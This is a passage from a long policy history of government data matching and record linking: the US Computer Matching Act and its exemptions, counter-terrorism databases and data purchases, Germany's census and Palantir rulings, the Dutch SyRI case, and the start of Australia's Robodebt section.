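- statistical matches that produce totals without personal identifiers;
- research whose data officials may not use for decisions about particular people;
- matches by a law-enforcement agency to gather evidence against a named person, once an investigation of that person has begun;
- several kinds of tax match, including tax administration, disclosures to state tax officials, and the interception of refunds to collect debts;
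- routine administrative matches of personnel records, and matches that an agency makes using only its own files, provided that the aim is not to act against federal employees;
- matches for foreign counterintelligence, and background checks for security clearances.

Congress has since added other exemptions. The exemption for an agency's own files was probably the broadest in practice. A department that ran several benefit programs could compare their rolls and cut off people's benefits without an agreement, a board's approval or the verification the act otherwise required, although the program's own rules might still protect those people. The act's conditions applied mainly when records left the agency, so a larger agency could do more matching without meeting them.

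The security exemption came from an agency that wanted it. In *House Passes Computer Matching Act (H.R. 4699) with Exemption Intact*, Bacon (1988) told the CIA's director of security that the clearance clause was one "we worked out with the Committee last summer".

### Regulating matches without authorizing them

The 1988 act sets the procedure for matches but does not permit or forbid any particular one. An agency needs legal authority from another source, such as a statute that orders the match or a routine use under the Privacy Act. Under section 9, nothing in the act authorizes a national data bank that links other agencies' records, the direct linking of federal computer systems, or any match that lacks authority in other law.

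Section 9 prevents officials from citing the 1988 act as permission to build the national data center that Congress had rejected twenty years earlier. It is not a complete ban, because another law could still permit one. Congress also left the routine-use exception unchanged, so agencies could still rely on the reading of "compatible" that had allowed Project Match.

The case for the act rests mostly on due process. A wrong match does harm when an agency acts on it, and losing a month's benefit may be serious for a family on welfare. In *15,844 Welfare Recipients v. King*, a 1979 Massachusetts case, Judge Garrity halted a fraud investigation that had begun with a computer match, and the state had to restore benefits its staff had improperly cut off. But few people could bring such a case, and many never knew that a match had taken place. A duty to verify matches before stopping benefits also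 protects people who have no lawyer.

Clarke objects that the procedure made matching respectable, arguing that the act "effectively authorised all matching programs" in return for limited controls. When he interviewed American officials in 1991 and 1992, after the act had taken effect, he found them "robustly self-confident" about work that agencies had previously been reluctant to discuss. By then, an official whose match had vague authority in 1985 could point to a signed agreement and a board's approval. Clarke concedes that more information became public, which made research like his own possible.

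The boards' record supports the objection. GAO's *Computer Matching* (1993) found that the new process had not led them to cancel any existing program or refuse any proposed one, and found no evidence that they based their decisions on privacy requirements. This outcome was likely, since the members worked for an agency that was a party to the match, and they included inspectors general, who had been among the strongest supporters of matching.

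Clarke's argument is weaker on the duties to verify matches and hear challenges, because these apply however readily a board approves. Matching was also accepted before the act, since OMB had already treated it as a routine use and Congress had required the states to do it. Congress could have narrowed the routine-use exception in 1988, but it chose instead to make matches more accurate and better documented, and left the agencies to decide which ones to propose.

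## 1989 to 2024: new mandates, exemptions and counter-terrorism databases

As part of welfare reform in 1996, Congress ordered the creation of the National Directory of New Hires, a national file of almost everyone who takes a job. Its main purpose was to find parents who owed child support and had gone to work in another state. More than two dozen states already kept registers of new employees, but a state's register could not show who had been hired elsewhere.

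### The National Directory of New Hires

An employer must send the state each new employee's name, address and Social Security number, generally within 20 days of hiring. The state has five business days to enter the report and three more to pass it to the National Directory of New Hires, run by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the successor to HEW. States also send HHS quarterly data on wages and unemployment claims. At least every two business days, HHS compares the directory with a registry of child support cases and reports any match to the state handling the case, which can order the employer to withhold child support from the parent's pay. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Directory of New Hires* (2025) gives HHS's estimate that the directory located 4.1 million parents and presumed fathers in fiscal year 2023, when it took in about 815 million records.

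In a passage that the Department of Labor quoted that year, the congressional conference report on the 1996 law gave one purpose for the information, which was to locate people to establish paternity and to set, change or enforce support orders. But the law itself also opened the directory to several other users, and later laws added more. One of the original users was the Social Security Administration, which was to receive "all information" in the directory.

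| Year of law | User | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | State welfare agencies | Running cash welfare |
| 1996 | Treasury | Checking claims to a tax credit for low earners, and employment claimed on tax returns |
| 1996 | Social Security Administration | Checking disability and other benefits |
| 1999 | Education Department | Collecting defaulted student loans and overpaid grants |
| 2004 | Housing department | Checking the jobs and incomes of people in housing programs |
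| 2004 | State unemployment agencies | Finding claimants who have gone back to work |
| 2004 | Treasury | Collecting other debts owed to the government |
| 2006 | State food stamp agencies | Checking eligibility, which became compulsory under a 2014 law |
| 2008 | State child welfare and foster care agencies | Running their programs |
| 2009 | State Medicaid and children's health programs | Checking eligibility, though apparently no state has ever used this power |
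| 2017 | GAO | Audits |
| 2018 | Agriculture Department | Checking incomes in rural housing programs |

Most of these uses resemble the one before. If the government may use the directory to check a welfare claim, it is hard to explain why it shouldn't check a housing subsidy. But a parent who owed child support was the original target, and the later users were interested in tenants, students and people out of work. The limit to child support therefore eroded, and it did so openly, by statute. (Congress overrode local limits in the same way in 1996, when it barred states and cities from forbidding their officials to share people's immigration status with federal immigration authorities.)

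A second limit, that nobody may receive the directory's data without a law permitting it, has worked much better. Officials who wanted access for their agencies had to persuade Congress, and they mostly failed. Presidents' budgets for 2015 and 2016 proposed access for the IRS for general tax enforcement. Later budgets proposed it for the Census Bureau, the Railroad Retirement Board and a Treasury service that screens federal payments. None of these was on the list of authorized users in March 2025. If the Privacy Act's routine-use exception had been enough, the agency holding the data could have granted such requests itself by publishing a notice.

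HHS must also delete every record within 24 months. Researchers complain that this is too little time to see whether a training program raised people's wages, which suggests that the rule has some effect. It limits how far back an official can look, but new reports keep replacing the old ones, so it doesn't limit how many people the official can look up.

Expiry dates also limited record matching. Congress required the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) to match its records with the directory from late 2007 until 2011, and again for 180 days from September 2013. The requirement then lapsed, and Congress had not revived it by 2025.

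### Exemptions from the 1988 act

Even when a law orders a match, agencies must still follow the 1988 act's requirements for written agreements, review boards and verification. Congress began loosening those requirements in 1990. It let a board waive independent verification if the information only identified a person and gave the amount of a benefit, and if the board had a "high degree of confidence" in its accuracy. OMB proposed guidance in 1991 on what would justify such confidence but never issued a final version, according to Ortiz.

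Congress then took whole classes of matches out of the act:

- in 1997, matches connected with levies on government payments, which added to the tax exemptions of 1988;
- in 1999, matches of prisoner records that help the Social Security Administration stop benefits to inmates;
- in 2010, matches by HHS to find fraud, waste and abuse;
- in 2014, certain matches for tax-favored savings accounts for disabled people;
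- in 2016, matches by inspectors general for their audits and investigations.

The 2014 exemption refers to a section of law that, as Ortiz points out, does not exist.

The exemption for prisoners removed safeguards from a match that seemed to work. The chairman of the House Ways and Means Committee credited the match with finding more than 720,000 inmates who were improperly receiving benefits between 1997 and 2009. Prison rolls are simpler than records of household income, but a mistyped Social Security number can still stop the wrong person's check.

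Verification matters more where the underlying records are poor. GAO's *Computer Matching Act* (2014) describes a 2009 law that let states check the citizenship of children applying for health coverage against Social Security records. It cites a policy analyst at an advocacy group, who said that Alabama's match wrongly flagged more than 1,000 children in the first year, and that they would have lost benefits if nobody had checked the results.

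Inspectors general had the strongest argument for an exemption, because they needed approval to match records from a board of senior officials at the agency they investigated. *Data Matching Barriers Prevent Inspectors General from Reaching Full Potential*, by the watchdog group POGO, describes the right of appeal to OMB as a protection against boards that might suppress an embarrassing investigation. Inspectors general's offices at four of the seven agencies GAO reviewed told it that the approval process discouraged them from matching at all. Their accounts are some of the best evidence that the 1988 act ever prevented a match. Congress exempted inspectors general within three years of GAO's findings.

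The exemption gave investigators more independence from the officials they investigate. It also removed the act's guarantee of verification for benefit recipients in those matches.

A January 2013 law relaxed the procedure for other matches aimed at improper payments. It gave boards 60 days to decide, let them approve a match for up to three years, and allowed agreements to omit a specific estimate of savings. At a 2011 hearing, the chairman had said that the 1988 act came from "a different technology world". Agency staff had complained that reviews took too long and approvals expired too soon.

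Meanwhile, Congress ended two reports that had helped it oversee how agencies used records. The 1988 act required OMB to combine the boards' reports into one for Congress, with details of costs, benefits and waivers. A 1998 law abolished that report. A 1995 law, which *The Privacy Act* (Relyea, 2002) lists among the act's amendments, ended OMB's broader report to Congress on the Privacy Act, which had been due every two years.

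Boards still report to OMB, and agencies must post their agreements online, but nobody enforces the posting requirement. In October 2022 the Education Department's website listed one matching program in operation, while a notice in the *Federal Register* described a program due to run until March 2023. Ortiz found no central list of active programs and no body responsible for assessing the exempt ones. Statutes weakened the limits on exempt matches, and the loss of reporting made the effects harder to see.

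### One query at a time

Agencies also disagreed about which of the remaining matches the act covered. GAO's 2014 review looked at seven agencies with 82 active agreements, 34 of them at the Social Security Administration. Officials at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and VA said the act applied only when a computer compared two complete systems of records, so they thought it did not cover a query about one person. The Social Security Administration took a similar view of its arrangement with VA, whose employees looked people up in Social Security's records through a terminal. An official there preferred a simpler kind of agreement because it was quicker to approve. The Agriculture, Education and Health departments treated queries about one person as covered.

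Suppose a benefits office receives 10 million applications a year and queries another agency's file about each one. By the end of the year, it has checked the same people as a single match of 10 million records would have, with the same chance of error for each person. The queries raise less of a privacy concern because they reach only people who have applied, while a full match exposes everyone in both files. But the duty to verify exists to protect applicants from mistakes.

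The drafting history favors the broader reading. In 1988 the Senate committee wrote that checks on specific individuals "are subject to the bill". OMB's guidance the following year gave a state employee entering an applicant's details into a federal system as an example of a match. But OMB never said explicitly whether single queries counted. GAO asked it to, and in August 2017 OMB declined, saying its guidance was already clear. According to GAO's record of the responses, OMB rejected three of the four recommendations and accepted only the one on annual reports from the boards.

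This limit eroded through reinterpretation, as the routine-use rule had in the 1970s. Agencies that interpreted the act narrowly avoided its paperwork, and the office responsible for guiding them let them decide how to interpret it.

### What matching saved

Official reports credited matching with large gains. The Social Security Administration estimated that using the New Hires directory in 2015 cost about $175 million and saved about $923 million, or more than $5 for every dollar spent. In a 2005 pilot in three states, adding the directory to the states' own data turned up 50% more cases of potential unemployment fraud in one quarter. GAO's *Benefit and Loan Programs* estimated in 2000 that about $648 million of one year's Supplemental Security Income overpayments could have been avoided or caught sooner with the directory and bank data. A House subcommittee reported that Colorado had earned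 a 4,000% return from a system that compares benefit rolls between states.

Some of these gains are probably real, because new wage data can show that someone has gone back to work. But the figures measure different things, including potential fraud that has not been proven and overpayments that agencies have found but not necessarily recovered.

The agencies' own analyses were seldom good enough to settle the matter. In 1990 GAO found that most states did not collect sufficient data on costs and benefits, and in 1993 GAO found little support for the federal agencies' estimates. By 2014 the problem was still there. GAO looked for four basic elements in 68 cost-benefit analyses:

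| Element | Analyses that left it out |
|---|---|
| Staff costs | 14 |
| Computer costs | 14 |
| Future improper payments avoided | 13 |
| Past overpayments and debts recovered | 33 |

Only two of the 68 contained all four. The boards approved every agreement anyway. Five of the seven agencies later wrote better procedures.

Even a sound cost-benefit analysis might not have stopped a match that Congress had ordered, because OMB's guidance does not require such a match to save money. One agreement in force in 2022 covered checks on the immigration status of people who buy health insurance through government marketplaces. It stated that its analysis did not show the program was likely to be cost-effective. Checking eligibility may be worth doing even when it costs more than it saves, but the cost test then does not limit these matches.

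### Total Information Awareness

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, officials wanted to link records for a purpose that the 1988 act did not cover. In January 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set up an Information Awareness Office under John Poindexter, a retired admiral whose Iran-Contra convictions had been overturned on appeal. The office's main program, Total Information Awareness, was to develop software to search government and commercial databases for patterns of travel, purchases and communications that might precede an attack.

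Unlike welfare matching, which starts from an eligibility rule, this program would have started from a guess about how terrorists behave and looked for people who fitted it. Terrorists are so rare that nearly all the hits would have been false. Wrongly flagging 0.5% of 290 million people would produce about 1.45 million innocent suspects. Poindexter's office answered that analysts would combine several kinds of evidence before acting. It also funded research on a "privacy appliance", a device that would hide people's identities until an analyst had authority to see them and would log every search.

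The program became widely known in November 2002 and drew fierce criticism. In February 2003 Congress demanded a full report and barred the government from using the system on Americans without specific approval. The Pentagon renamed it Terrorism Information Awareness. That summer the office running the program proposed a market in which traders would bet on events such as assassinations, and Poindexter resigned. In September Congress cut off the program's funding and closed the office.

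This limit held, in that Congress stopped a program officials wanted before anyone used it on the public. But the same law let work on some of the tools continue for foreign intelligence, with the details in a classified annex. The journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* in 2006 that two important parts of the program had moved, under new code names, to a research group at the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA). Closing the program ended its privacy research, which was designed to answer opponents' objections. As with the data center in the 1960s, opponents had defeated a named project with a visible office, but the techniques remained available.

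### The five-year rule at the National Counterterrorism Center

The National Counterterrorism Center, created in 2004, brings together intelligence on terrorism from across the government. Rules written in 2008 let it obtain other agencies' files but generally gave it 180 days to remove any information about Americans with no apparent link to terrorism.

On Christmas Day 2009, a Nigerian man, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit. His father had already warned an American embassy about him, and reviews found that agencies had held several relevant pieces of information without connecting them. Officials concluded that 180 days was too short a time to keep records, because the importance of a travel or visa record might not become clear until a later tip arrived.

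In March 2012 the attorney general, the director of national intelligence and the director of the National Counterterrorism Center signed new rules that gave the center three ways to use another agency's data. Its analysts could log in to the agency's system, ask the agency to run a search, or copy the entire dataset. The center could keep a copied dataset for up to five years, about ten times the old limit, unless the agency supplying it negotiated a shorter period. It could keep any information it judged to be about terrorism for longer. Analysts could search a copied dataset for patterns as well as for known suspects. All searches had to aim at finding terrorism information, and the center had to audit them.

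The Privacy Act did little to stop agencies from sharing the file. They could send it under a routine use for counter-terrorism, a purpose the 1988 act did not cover. Julia Angwin of *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that Mary Ellen Callahan, the chief privacy officer at DHS, had objected to the change inside the government, calling it a "sea change", but officials overruled her.

The 180-day limit eroded completely. The executive branch had written it and later rewrote it without a vote in Congress. Officials had a serious reason for the change, and the audits may well have restrained analysts. But the new rules reversed the usual order of an investigation, because the center could hold everyone's records in case a ground for suspicion appeared, instead of asking for a person's record once there was one.

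### Fusion centers

Federal money also went to fusion centers, state and local offices where police and federal agencies pool information. There were more than 70 by 2012. That October, after a two-year inquiry, the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, led by the Democrat Carl Levin and the Republican Tom Coburn, reported that DHS could not say how much it had spent on the centers. The department's estimates ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion.

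The subcommittee examined 610 draft intelligence reports that DHS staff at the centers had filed over 13 months. Reviewers at the department's headquarters cancelled 188 of them. DHS published 386 unclassified reports, 94 of which had some connection to terrorism. The investigators found none that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped disrupt an active plot. DHS replied that the inquiry relied on old data and misunderstood the centers, which also deal with ordinary crime. That is a fair point about the centers' usefulness to local police, but Congress had paid for them mainly to defend against terrorism.

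Some of the drafts described lawful activity, including a Muslim group's reading list and a talk on parenting at a mosque. The Privacy Act forbids agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights unless a statute or the person allows it, or the record is relevant to authorized law enforcement. Reviewers enforced this limit because they had the power to stop a report, and they cancelled about 40 drafts over concerns about privacy or civil liberties. Enforcement was still incomplete, because the department kept cancelled drafts for a year or more with no clear legal basis.

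### Buying the data instead

An agency that cannot easily obtain another agency's records, or a warrant, can sometimes buy the information it wants. Many phone apps share the phone's location to sell advertising. Data brokers collect and sell these locations, usually labeled with an advertising ID instead of a name. But a phone that spends every night at one address and every weekday at another is not hard to link to a person, especially for an agency that already has records of home addresses and employers.

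The 1988 act does not cover such purchases because it defines the source of matched records as a federal, state or local government agency. Ortiz notes that the Senate's original bill would have included companies, but the House removed them. Even if it included companies, the act would not cover most purchases for police or intelligence work because of their purpose.

Constitutional law leaves a similar gap. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a long record of a phone's location from the phone company. Agencies have interpreted the ruling as not applying to data anyone can buy.

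In March 2023 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, told senators that, to his knowledge, the bureau was not then buying location data derived from internet advertising. Three years later, according to Gizmodo's *Kash Patel Admits the FBI Is Buying Private Data on Americans*, Senator Ron Wyden read that statement to Wray's successor, Kash Patel, and asked whether it was still true. Patel would not promise that the FBI would refrain from buying such data. "We do purchase commercially available information that's consistent with the Constitution," he testified on March 18, 2026 (FedScoop, 2026). That sentence did not mention location data, but he was answering a question about it, and The Washington Times (2026) treated his answer as a reversal of Wray's account.

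Wyden called the practice an end run around the Fourth Amendment. Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the intelligence committee, defended it, arguing that the FBI should be able to use what is already for sale. His argument has some appeal, since it would be odd if an advertiser could follow a suspect's phone and the FBI could not. But unlike an advertiser, the FBI can arrest people and combine the data with government files.

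Wray's description of what the bureau was doing did not bind his successor. Internal policies are not much more binding. Wyden (2026), in *Wyden Calls on Senate to Reform Mass Surveillance, Protect Americans' Rights*, complained that Joshua Rudd, the nominee to lead the NSA, would not commit to the agency's past policy of not buying Americans' location data. The warrant rule still applies when an agency seeks data from a phone company, but it has eroded in practice for agencies that can buy similar data elsewhere.

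In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 for a bill to stop police and intelligence agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate did not pass it. Senators Ron Wyden and Mike Lee have since introduced the Government Surveillance Reform Act, which would require a warrant for such purchases, partly because AI can now analyze the data in bulk. The House has a similar bill, according to *FBI is buying data that can be used to track people, Patel says* (2026), a report by the campaign site Ban the Cams.

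The bills' fate is now tied to Section 702, a law that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. The collection also includes some Americans' messages. Reformers want new limits on purchases as a condition of renewing the law. In June 2026 the House failed to pass a short-term extension, as Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported. The law was still expired in late August, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) urged Congress to use the pause to address warrantless surveillance of Americans.

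The lapse did not stop agencies from buying data, because they had never needed Section 702 to do so. By November 2026, supporters of renewal were trying to attach it to the annual defense bill. In *Don't hand Trump warrantless mass surveillance powers in year-end defense budget!*, Demand Progress asked Congress to refuse the attachment unless the bill also closed the gap for purchased data.

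## 1983 to 2026: limits set by courts and inquiries outside the United States

Germany planned a census for 27 April 1983. Answers were compulsory, and the law let town halls check them against the population registers and correct the registers, which officials used for many other purposes. It also let the statistics offices pass individual records to other authorities. Opponents called for a boycott, and some filed complaints with the Federal Constitutional Court, which can strike down a statute before anyone has applied it. The court suspended the census two weeks before it was due to start.

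### Germany: the census judgment

In its judgment of 15 December 1983, the court accepted the census itself but struck down the comparison with the registers and several of the transfers. It derived a right to *informational self-determination* from the constitution's protection of human dignity and personal freedom. This is a person's right to decide, in principle, who may learn and use facts about them. Parliament can restrict the right, but only for an overriding public interest and through a law clear enough for people to see what will happen to their data.

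The court reasoned that computers meant no data was "insignificant" any longer, because a harmless fact can become revealing when joined to others. It also worried that people who can't tell what the authorities know about them may stop going to meetings or joining groups, which harms democracy as well as the people concerned. On this view, the state injures a person by using their data without justification, even if they lose no money. The US Supreme Court took nearly the opposite view of damages in Stanmore Cooper's case.

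The register comparison failed because it used the same answers both to produce statistics and to correct the registers. A state can compel everyone to answer detailed questions for statistics partly because no official will act on any one person's answers, and correcting the registers broke that condition. This limit held in later censuses. Parliament passed a new law without the comparison, and the census went ahead in 1987. The 2011 census drew heavily on the population registers, but data moved only from the registers into the statistics.

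After September 11, 2001, German police forces searched university, registration and immigration records for men who fitted a profile of the hijackers. In North Rhine-Westphalia alone, they collected data on about 5.2 million people. The searches apparently exposed no terrorists. In 2006, several years after the searches had ended, the Constitutional Court ruled that police could use this method only against a specific danger.

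### Automated analysis as a separate intrusion

In 2017 the state of Hesse bought Gotham, a data-analysis system made by the American company Palantir, and named it hessenDATA. The police had the system for a year before the state parliament passed a law specifically authorizing its use. Hamburg copied most of the law in 2019 but never used its version. Complainants supported by GFF, a Berlin civil-rights group, challenged the Hesse law, and others challenged Hamburg's.

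The system drew on three police databases, which held criminal records, records of every case the police handled (including data on victims and witnesses), and material kept for future investigations. Analysts could also use the contents of seized phones and lists of phones that had connected to a particular mast. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023), 2,099 people had access to the platform and used it in about 14,000 cases a year. In 2,000 of these, the police were responding to a danger. The other 12,000 were precautionary, and the court ruled only on the power to use the platform in precautionary cases.

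Hesse had a serious argument for the software. The NSU, a neo-Nazi group, had murdered people across Germany for years while police forces failed to connect the killings, and the state blamed such failures partly on separate databases with separate rules. The court agreed that linking police files was a legitimate aim and that no less intrusive method would work as well.

But the court held that automated analysis intrudes on people's rights separately from the original collection of their data. The judges explained that purpose limitation dates from a time when people did most of the linking and could do only so much of it. The software is designed to remove that limit, so a rule that depended on the limit may no longer be enough. The court thus treated capability creep as a constitutional problem. In Germany, greater speed and reach can themselves require a stricter law, while an American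 agency usually needs no new authority to speed up a lawful match.

How strict depends on how much data the police may use and what the software may do with them:

| What the law permits | What it must require |
|---|---|
| Wide data and powerful methods, such as building profiles of people's movements or relationships | An identifiable danger to something especially important, such as life, liberty or the security of the state |
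| Data and methods limited enough to make the intrusion less serious | An identifiable danger to something of considerable weight, or an especially important interest without such a danger |
| Nothing that officers could not realistically find by hand, only more slowly, or a search only for dangerous places | Purpose limitation may be enough |

An *identifiable danger* requires more than a hunch, but the attack need not be imminent. Suppose an informant reports that a named man is collecting weapons and talks of attacking a synagogue this autumn. The police know what kind of attack to expect, roughly when, and who may carry it out, so the test is probably met. A general rise in antisemitic crime would not meet it, because experience alone is not enough.

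If a parliament wants police to search before any such danger exists, it must write the restrictions into the statute, including basic rules on which datasets the platform may contain, a ban on self-learning systems and limits on how much the software does without a person. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023) explains that the test is what the law would allow, so police cannot make a broad law constitutional by promising to use it narrowly. Hesse's officers said they ran precautionary analyses only when someone had apparently committed a listed crime and might commit a similar one, but the judges still found the law too broad. They also rejected the defence that the most intrusive kinds of analysis were not yet technically possible.

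The court voided Hamburg's provision immediately but let Hesse keep using its own until the end of September 2023, provided that officers justified each analysis in writing and left out material from phone taps, bugged homes and similar surveillance. The limit held in Hamburg, where nobody had used the power. In Hesse, it had eroded over more than five years of hessenDATA before the court partly restored it.

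### What German governments did with the judgment

The ruling set out how legislatures could authorize the software. Hesse rewrote its law in July 2023 and kept the system. North Rhine-Westphalia already used Palantir's software. On the day of the judgment, Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, promised a legal basis for a similar system called VeRA, according to Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023), and the state passed one in 2024. Baden-Württemberg signed a contract with Palantir in March 2025 and, like Hesse, changed its police law to allow the software only afterward, in November.

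Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why legislatures have made so little use of the court's suggestions for reducing the intrusion, especially choosing which files to include. One likely reason is that the court lets parliaments either keep the data broad and accept a high threshold, or narrow the data and lower the threshold. Police who have paid for a platform that searches everything will usually prefer to keep the data broad.

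The federal government followed in May 2026 with a bill for the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) and the federal border police. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026) would let the BKA join and analyze any data it may already access, but only if specific facts indicate that someone has committed a serious crime or will commit one within a foreseeable time. The wording on future crimes closely follows the court's threshold. The bill would also forbid decisions that seriously harm someone and rest only on the software.

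Other parts of the bill are looser. The platform may not connect directly to civil registers, but officers may run targeted queries of those registers, including automated ones, and add the results. As in the American dispute over single lookups, enough queries can supply much of the data that a direct connection would. The head of the BKA or one of its own lawyers, rather than a court, would approve each analysis. The BKA could also use personal data to train self-learning systems and pass data to private companies for that purpose. GFF (2026) objected to this in the draft, and to the use of private software such as Gotham on the police's most sensitive data. The bill excludes data from some especially intrusive measures and requires the recipients to maintain secrecy.

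Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse zur Abwehr von Gefahren*|

 companion bill would give the BKA a similar power to prevent international terrorism.

The government expects to spend about €20 million in each of 2027 and 2028 on building the federal platform. Running costs, including licences, would reach €27 million a year by 2030. According to dpa-AFX's *Bundestag berät über neue Digitalbefugnisse für die Polizei* (2026), Parliament first debated the bills on 8 July 2026. Experts' views at a September hearing ranged from approval to complete rejection, according to the Bundestag's *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026). In late October the powers were still only planned.

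Critics disagree about the main fault. Brüning (2026), in *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, attacks the parallel changes to criminal procedure for setting low thresholds and not requiring a judge's approval. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, argues that officers looking for one relevant item in a large body of data will end up searching an even larger one. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, argues that the intrusion occurs when police pool the files of suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders, before they run any analysis. Botta considers the existing powers unconstitutional because they set no time limits or thresholds for that storage.

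Botta's argument is hard to answer. The federal bill requires the same suspicion for joining the files as for analyzing them, but the government wants results as fast as possible during an attack. Gathering the files first would probably take too long, so the police have a strong reason to keep them joined.

The choice of supplier has caused more political trouble than the thresholds. Ulrich Kelber, a former federal data protection commissioner, argues in *Gläserne Bürger:innen, abhängiger Staat* (2026) that such systems shift power from citizens to the state and from the state to private firms. Hesse's Palantir licence is due to end in 2027, according to ntv's *Debatte über Polizei-Software "Hessendata" wieder im Fokus* (2026). North Rhine-Westphalia's interior minister, Herbert Reul, wants a European alternative but thinks it would be "mad" to give up modern technology, as Schalamon (2026)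 reported in *Herbert Reul fordert europäische Alternative zu Palantir-Software*. Replacing Palantir would reduce dependence on an American company but would not help witnesses whose details are in the pooled data.

The EU's AI Act adds some duties because it will usually class these tools as high-risk (Pfeffer 2026, *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*). Germany's intelligence services have meanwhile moved ahead of its federal police, gaining new AI powers in a broad reform of intelligence law that the Bundestag passed on 13 November 2026 (Hausding 2026, *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht*). In *Anything goes in der „Zeitenwende“?*, Buchheim and Harnisch (2026) complain that the drafters treated urgency as a "magic formula" that excused them from established safeguards. They also question why the law restrains the foreign and domestic services differently, when the domestic one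 deserves the stricter control.

### The Netherlands: SyRI

SyRI, short for "system risk indication", was a Dutch system for finding people who might be cheating on benefits, allowances or taxes. A law that took effect in 2014 allowed it to combine seventeen categories of records, including work, tax, property, debts, education, benefits and health insurance.

A project began when two or more bodies, such as a city council and the tax authority, asked the social affairs minister to run it, usually on a poor neighbourhood. They sent their files to a separate data office, which replaced names with codes, joined the records and compared them with a *risk model*, a set of indicators thought to suggest fraud. Very low water use at a registered address, for example, might suggest that a claimant lived elsewhere. The office then identified the people the model had flagged and sent their records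 to the labour inspectorate for a second check. The inspectorate reported the people it still suspected to the participating bodies, and the reports could stay on a register for two years. The law did not require anyone to tell the people concerned.

The codes gave some protection, because the data office did not need to read everyone's file under their name, but they did not protect people the model flagged wrongly. Outsiders could not work out how often that happened because the government kept the models secret. The newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported in 2019 that SyRI had not uncovered any new cases of fraud.

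Civil-society groups, two individuals and the country's largest trade union federation sued, and the State replied that the law contained enough safeguards (The Hague District Court, 2020). Before the ruling, an interview in the Asser Institute's *Curtailing the surveillance state* compared the secret models to the methods of intelligence agencies. Fraud investigators have a reason for secrecy, since a cheat who knows the indicators can avoid them. But secrecy also prevented the court from testing the State's description of what the software did.

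On 5 February 2020 the court held that the law breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepted that the state had a pressing need to detect fraud, as OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* notes with some disappointment. But it found that the law did not fairly balance that aim against people's privacy. The main reason, according to Rechtspraak's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, the judiciary's English summary, was that the system was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The judges were also concerned that using it only in poor districts could reinforce prejudice against their residents.

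The government did not appeal. The court stopped SyRI but did not make the State reveal its risk models or destroy the data it had already collected, according to ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comite voor Mensenrechten et al v Netherlands*. The ruling initially prompted the employment agency to review its own fraud systems and city councils to question theirs, according to the Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory*. But in December 2022 the journalists' group Lighthouse Reports found that officials had continued a slimmed-down version of the neighbourhood projects.

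Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on extreme poverty, said in Scoop's *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* that officials had experimented with SyRI's predecessors for nearly a decade before parliament gave SyRI a legal basis "almost unnoticed".

In April 2020, less than three months after the judgment, the government introduced a bill on data processing by partnerships. Opponents called it "Super SyRI". The Dutch data protection authority advised the Senate to reject it, but the Senate passed it in June 2024 and it took effect in March 2025. The law covers four existing kinds of partnership, which deal with financial crime, unexplained wealth, organized crime, and people whose problems involve both care and public safety. These partnerships let police, prosecutors, tax officials and councils pool records, and some can include private bodies such as banks.

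The new law restored statutory authority to join records across agencies and analyze them for signs of wrongdoing, and extended that authority well beyond welfare, though it did not revive SyRI itself. It answers some of the court's objections by requiring a person to check an automated result before a partnership passes it on. It also requires outside audits of the partnerships and a committee to advise on whether their work is lawful. The 2020 ruling stopped SyRI, but it became a weaker limit on the wider practice of linking records once lawmakers wrote a better-drafted law. Whether the new safeguards satisfy the Convention will probably depend on how much the partnerships disclose about their indicators.

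### Australia: from the 1990 law to Robodebt

Australia's first big fight over linking records was about a national identity card. The government abandoned the card in 1987 and instead strengthened the tax file number, which ministers said would be used only for tax. In 1990 Parliament let officials use the number to match tax records with benefit records.

The Data-matching Program (Assistance and Tax) Act of 1990 was fairly strict. It named the agencies, set out the steps of each match and capped matching cycles at nine a year. Agencies had fixed deadlines for destroying data they did not need. Before cutting a payment or demanding money, an agency had to write to the person with the details and allow time for a reply.

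But those rules applied only to matches that used the tax file number. The welfare agency also had a program, run under voluntary guidelines, that compared benefit claims with employers' annual pay reports by name, birth date and address. Officials used that program as the basis for the debt-recovery scheme popularly known as Robodebt, which began in 2015. The limit in the 1990 act weakened because the agency could find the same people without using their tax file numbers.

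Before Robodebt, staff treated a mismatch between benefit and tax records as a lead. They asked the person, and if necessary the employer, for payslips. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, while the tax data usually showed only a total for a longer period, often the whole year. Robodebt removed most of the staff checks. People were sent a letter telling them to explain the difference online, sometimes for work done years earlier. If they did not reply or could not find their payslips, the system divided the annual total evenly across the year.

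Suppose a person earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, or A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses the job and claims benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. The averaging formula divides the A$26,000 by 26 fortnights and assigns them A$1,000 of income in each. Under simplified benefit rules, the full payment is A$550 a fortnight, reduced by 60 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$100.

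| 13 fortnights on benefits | True income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
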